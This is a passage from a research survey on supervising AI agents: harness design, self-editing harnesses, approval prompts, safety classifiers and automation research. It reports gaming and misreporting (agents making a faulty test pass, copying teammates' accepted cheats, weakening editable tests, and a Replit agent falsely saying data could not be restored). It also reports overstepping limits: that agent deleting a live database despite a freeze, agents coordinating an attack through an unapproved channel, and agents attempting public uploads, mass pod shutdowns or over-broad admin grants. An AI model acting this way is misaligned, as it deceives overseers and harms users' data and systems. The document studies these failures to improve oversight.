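| Receipt | Tasks completed, write absent | Tasks completed, write present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |

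The agents did best when the receipt was true. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If the row were a payment, the customer would pay twice. A harness that shortens or tidies the context can therefore introduce errors unless it checks its summary against the system's state.

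Earlier errors can also help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors, because some types of error may just be easier to repair, but it is a reason not to assume that every past mistake makes an agent perform worse.

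### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a team, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's context. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

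When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

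Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Rejection tells agents that the system doesn't permit the method, but the record still shows them that it works. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

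Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Because Vaid varied the records directly, the experiments show that one agent's output changes what the next agent does. When sixteen agents work on the same task with a shared record, their attempts are not independent, and agreement among them is weak evidence that the work is sound. The effect also appears without a team. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

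But not all models show this dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Clearing the context reduced the dependence. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Agents that edit their own harness

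When an agent edits its harness, the output of one run affects every later run. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write new rules for themselves after a failure, but software that the agents cannot edit decides whether to keep each rule. Where possible, this software replays up to three failed cases and up to two cases with results worth protecting. It keeps the rule if at least one failed case improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score falls by that much. If replay is impossible, it tries the rule in the next three sessions without checking for damage elsewhere.

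Agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the software kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 rejections, and 211 of the rejected rules had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. Cai and colleagues' validation rule is designed to prevent such losses. A harness that let agents keep every rule that fixed its own failure would have kept all 211. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the software rejected nothing.

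Average scores were higher with the self-editing harness in all 16 comparisons, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03, and only two of the differences were statistically clear on their own. So consistent a pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the gains may partly reflect extra computation, since the harness raised total cost by 72%. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule, so although the experiment shows that many proposed edits are harmful, it does not show how much the gate added to the final score.

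Approved rules may also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70 during the run, and an advantage of 0.017 became a deficit of 0.016, even though each rule had passed its own test. This happened in only one of the five configurations with detailed records, so it could be a coincidence. Similarly, gates that are each nonblocking alone can conflict when combined.

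Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, survey systems that rewrite the harness's code as well as its instructions. Either the agent's own model or a separate one proposes the edits, and most systems keep an edit only if it passes tests on other tasks. They argue that the tests, logs and permissions must stay out of the agent's reach, and cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests they could edit.

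In their own experiment, they had a stronger model edit a simple harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They then tested each edited version on 40 new software bugs, first with Flash and then with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per task with Flash | Solved with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 | 115,000 | 4 of 40 |
| Written rules added | 1 of 40 | 61,000 | 6 of 40 |
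| Rewritten at once, no gate | 17 of 40 | 452,000 | 12 of 40 |
| One part at a time, with a gate | 16 of 40 | 47,000 | 15 of 40 |

The gate barely changed the number of bugs Flash solved but had a large effect on cost, partly because it rejected any edit that exceeded a token limit. For example, it rejected an edit that raised the maximum number of turns from 12 to 18, which had improved results on the tasks used to design it but worsened them on others. The gated search also used about four times as many trial runs, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect.

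The written rules failed in a way that theory predicts. One rule prohibited the agent from finishing with an empty or untested change, yet the share of runs on one project that ended that way rose from 15% to 30%. When the gated search enforced the same requirement with code that blocks the final step, the share fell to zero.

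## Observations of deployed agents and the people who supervise them

In most of the experiments described so far, software decided which tool calls to refuse. In everyday use, a person often does this instead, either by approving an agent's actions one at a time or by watching it work and stepping in. Engineers studied this kind of supervision, which is the older meaning of "supervisory control", long before language models existed.

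### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of shared control between a person and a computer operating an undersea vehicle. The table groups these levels and adds the closest arrangement for an agent.

| Level | Who does what | Closest arrangement for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision, and the computer carries it out | The user types the command |
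| 2–4 | The computer lists options, suggests one or selects one, and the person decides whether to act on it | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer applies it |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | An approval prompt before each tool call |
| 6 | The computer announces an action in time for the person to stop it | A tool call that runs after a delay |
| 7 | The computer acts, then reports what it did | Automatic approval with a visible record |
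| 8–10 | The computer acts and reports only if someone asks, or only if it decides to | A background agent whose record nobody normally reads |

In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, these levels differ in which events the person can forbid. At level 5, every action is controllable. At level 6, an action is controllable only if the person notices it and reacts in time. At level 7, the person can't stop the action, only later ones. A user who lets an agent run two hundred commands without approval can still interrupt the task halfway, which can prevent harm that would take many commands but not harm done by a single command, such as one that deletes a database.

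### The ironies of automation

The levels describe what a person is allowed to do, but not how well they do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines human performance in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators with the remaining tasks, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process's output smoothly to a new target with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below it. An expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, and some used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. An operator who has to take over without warning lacks that picture,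 and has probably been called in because something unusual has gone wrong.

According to the research on attention that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

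People who watch a reliable system are predicted to lose the skill and attention they need to intervene, so the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge suggests regular hands-on control, practice on simulators and, for failures that unfold within seconds, an automatic response. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experimental paper, describes another proposed remedy, an intermediate level of automation that keeps the operator involved.

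### How companies limit their agents

Many companies that run agents supervise them closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. Sixty of those 86 responses gave the number of steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. The number was at most ten in 68% of them and fewer than five in 47%. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

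In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers define the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides only how to do each step. One team lets its agent explore without such constraints, but only in a sandbox, and tests check its changes before they go live.

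Several teams remove dangerous actions instead of relying on someone to refuse them. One company's agent investigates outages and files bug reports, but cannot change the production systems it reads. Another company's agent has only the access rights of the employee who uses it. In supervisory control terms, these companies have made the plant smaller, which leaves fewer dangerous actions that a tired reviewer could miss.

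Short runs should also help with Bainbridge's problem, because a person who steps in every few minutes stays in practice and knows the state of the task. The teams gave other reasons for keeping runs short, including that the tasks were difficult and the model's plans were unpredictable.

Pan and colleagues recruited through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and they expect their own contacts to be overrepresented among respondents. Some companies' policies kept them out of the interviews. The main results exclude agents that companies tried and abandoned. The survey can therefore show that surviving agents are tightly constrained, but not that they survived because of the constraints, since the abandoned agents may have been constrained just as tightly. The survey also ended in November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as o3 and Claude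 Opus 4.1, and companies may now allow longer runs.

### Approving, watching and interrupting

Coding agents often run with less supervision than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was to ask the user before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

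Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If so, experience makes users more active supervisors, contrary to what Bainbridge would predict. But most interruptions have little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to whether the work was going well, which is different from checking each command for damage. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

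Self-selection affects these curves too. Someone who quits the product after a bad experience never reaches 750 sessions, so the experienced group is made up of people satisfied enough to stay. Some of them may have approved everything automatically from the start.

The half-hour limit on attention rarely applies within a single turn, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. It matters more for the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January.

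Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, mostly outside Claude Code. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. A model classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so both figures are probably overestimates. However, customers may review work in ways that Anthropic can't observe.

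A later experiment by Anthropic tests the prediction about attention much more directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length.

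The classifier caught nearly everything that people caught, allowing only 6 commands that they refused. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so having a person click through every prompt would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have read more carefully if the files had been their own. Part of the decline over a session may also come from differences between testers, since people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Willison accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

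Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan gives them something to disagree with, and one plan is easier to judge than the two hundred commands that carry it out. Bainbridge similarly recommended that when a person must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow.

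Many users have also weakened the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything, for example by approving every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode, or what the software tends to flag, since the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

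Automatic review leaves people with fewer but harder decisions. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then takes over from an agent that has repeatedly proposed actions the classifier blocked as dangerous, possibly after hours without looking at the work. Bainbridge's account of sudden takeovers fits this situation closely, but none of these studies measured how well people handle it or whether they lose the skill to do the work themselves. The evidence therefore supports the part of the prediction about attention, while the part about skill remains untested.

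One way to keep reviewers alert would be to slip harmless fake dangers into the prompts, as the experiment did. Bainbridge considered a version of this and warned that operators will stop trusting a system that seems to fail more often.

### Turning proven runs into fixed workflows

A company can also reduce the need for supervision by giving the model less to decide. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of cloud network incidents a month. A model investigates each new kind of incident, and the system converts methods that keep working into ordinary code, so workflow control moves from the model back to the program one procedure at a time.

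| Type of execution | What the model does | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | Chooses the steps within a set scope; a person approves any change to the network | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | Interprets, classifies or summarises at certain steps of a fixed procedure | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic | Nothing | None |

The conversion borrows from process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing a process from its logs. After a successful investigation, software does the following:

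1. It reads the record of the run and lists the tool calls in order.
2. It identifies the conditions that led the agent to take one branch and not another.
3. It works out what kind of data each step takes in and produces, and which steps depend on which.
4. It replaces details such as device names and times with variables.
5. It marks each point where a person gave approval as a required approval.

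The result is a reusable template, which the agent follows at first. The template becomes a hybrid workflow once it has at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, at least 90% of the runs used the same sequence of actions, nobody has recently overridden the agent, and the workflow passes tests generated from earlier runs. Fixed rules then replace the model at the steps where it always gave the same answer. To become deterministic, the workflow needs at least fifty successful hybrid runs, 99% consistency in the model's remaining classifications, rules that cover every input variation seen so far, and a code review by a person.

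In eight months, the deterministic share of runs rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and 25% still left the steps to the agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending must have fallen by about 40%. The change in the mix is enough to explain this. If a hybrid run costs a tenth as much as an agent's run and a deterministic one costs nothing, the average cost is

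*0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.28*

of the original, a saving of 72%. Malik did not run a controlled comparison, though, and the figures come from one organisation. If the additional incidents were mostly simple ones, part of the saving would have happened anyway.

The method writes the program after many real runs, so it avoids a weakness of the workflows in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which models wrote before the first run. It works only for incidents that recur.

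Malik also argues that each conversion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and to check before it runs. It is easier to check, but a reproducible procedure also repeats its mistakes, and ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety. A procedure that breaks a safety rule in one run out of ten, independently each time, has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a violation. Fifty runs are better evidence, but a procedure that fails in one run out of a hundred would still complete all fifty without a failure about 60% of the time.

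For this reason, the system also moves workflows in the other direction. When a firmware update changed the format of one command's output, a deterministic procedure could no longer parse that output. The system returned the procedure to hybrid form, the model interpreted the new format, and after a series of clean runs the procedure became deterministic again. This worked because the failure was obvious. If the update had changed the meaning of a number without changing the format, the code might have kept running and produced a wrong result. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" is hard to follow when the change comes from someone else's update.

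### Steps that somebody could have refused

A single incident shows that an agent can produce a harmful sequence, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, because nobody has counted the runs in which agents had the same access and did no damage. Anthropic's sample of tool calls provides part of that count. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but there is no figure for how many were mistakes. Public cases are also a biased selection. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people may report some types of error more readily than others, and an agent that destroys a well-known entrepreneur's data is certain to attract attention. Public cases are more useful for working out which step somebody could have refused than for estimating how often agents do harm.

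In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the platform's rollback function worked.

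The last chance to prevent the deletion was to refuse the command that carried it out. Lemkin could not do so because the agent ran the command without asking him. Replit's software executed the agent's commands, so Replit could have blocked it, but the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. Lemkin wrote afterwards that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such platforms, and that the agent broke the next one within seconds. Gu and Zhu's assumption of complete mediation failed here because no gate between the agent and the database enforced the freeze.

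A gate alone might not have prevented the deletion. SaaStr said the biggest issue was that the agent had direct access to the production database during development sessions. A gate that classified every action in such a session as a change to test data would have allowed the deletion, and the failure would have been in faithful step tracking instead.

Replit responded by changing the plant. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor continues to use the development database after an application is published, so later changes there do not directly modify live data. Like the two-phase release, this adds a separate step before the agent's work takes effect.

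Lemkin also had to rely on the agent for information about the damage. When questioned, it produced an explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results. A model generates such explanations afterwards, as it does any other text, so they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent's claim about rollback was false, and Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged it. Supervisors need a way to check the system's state without relying on the agent.

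Complete mediation also failed in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face through an unapproved channel, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

Anthropic has published three internal cases in which the auto mode classifier refused the harmful step. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. This was the last chance to keep the report private, because strangers could copy it as soon as it appeared. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

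In the third case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent selected a role with full administrative control of the account. The user had requested this type of action, and only the argument was wrong. A gate that recorded the call only as "grant access" would have allowed it. To block the call, the gate would have needed a rule about which roles match which requests. The classifier caught all three cases, but Anthropic chose the examples, and a list of successful refusals cannot include actions that the classifier wrongly allowed.
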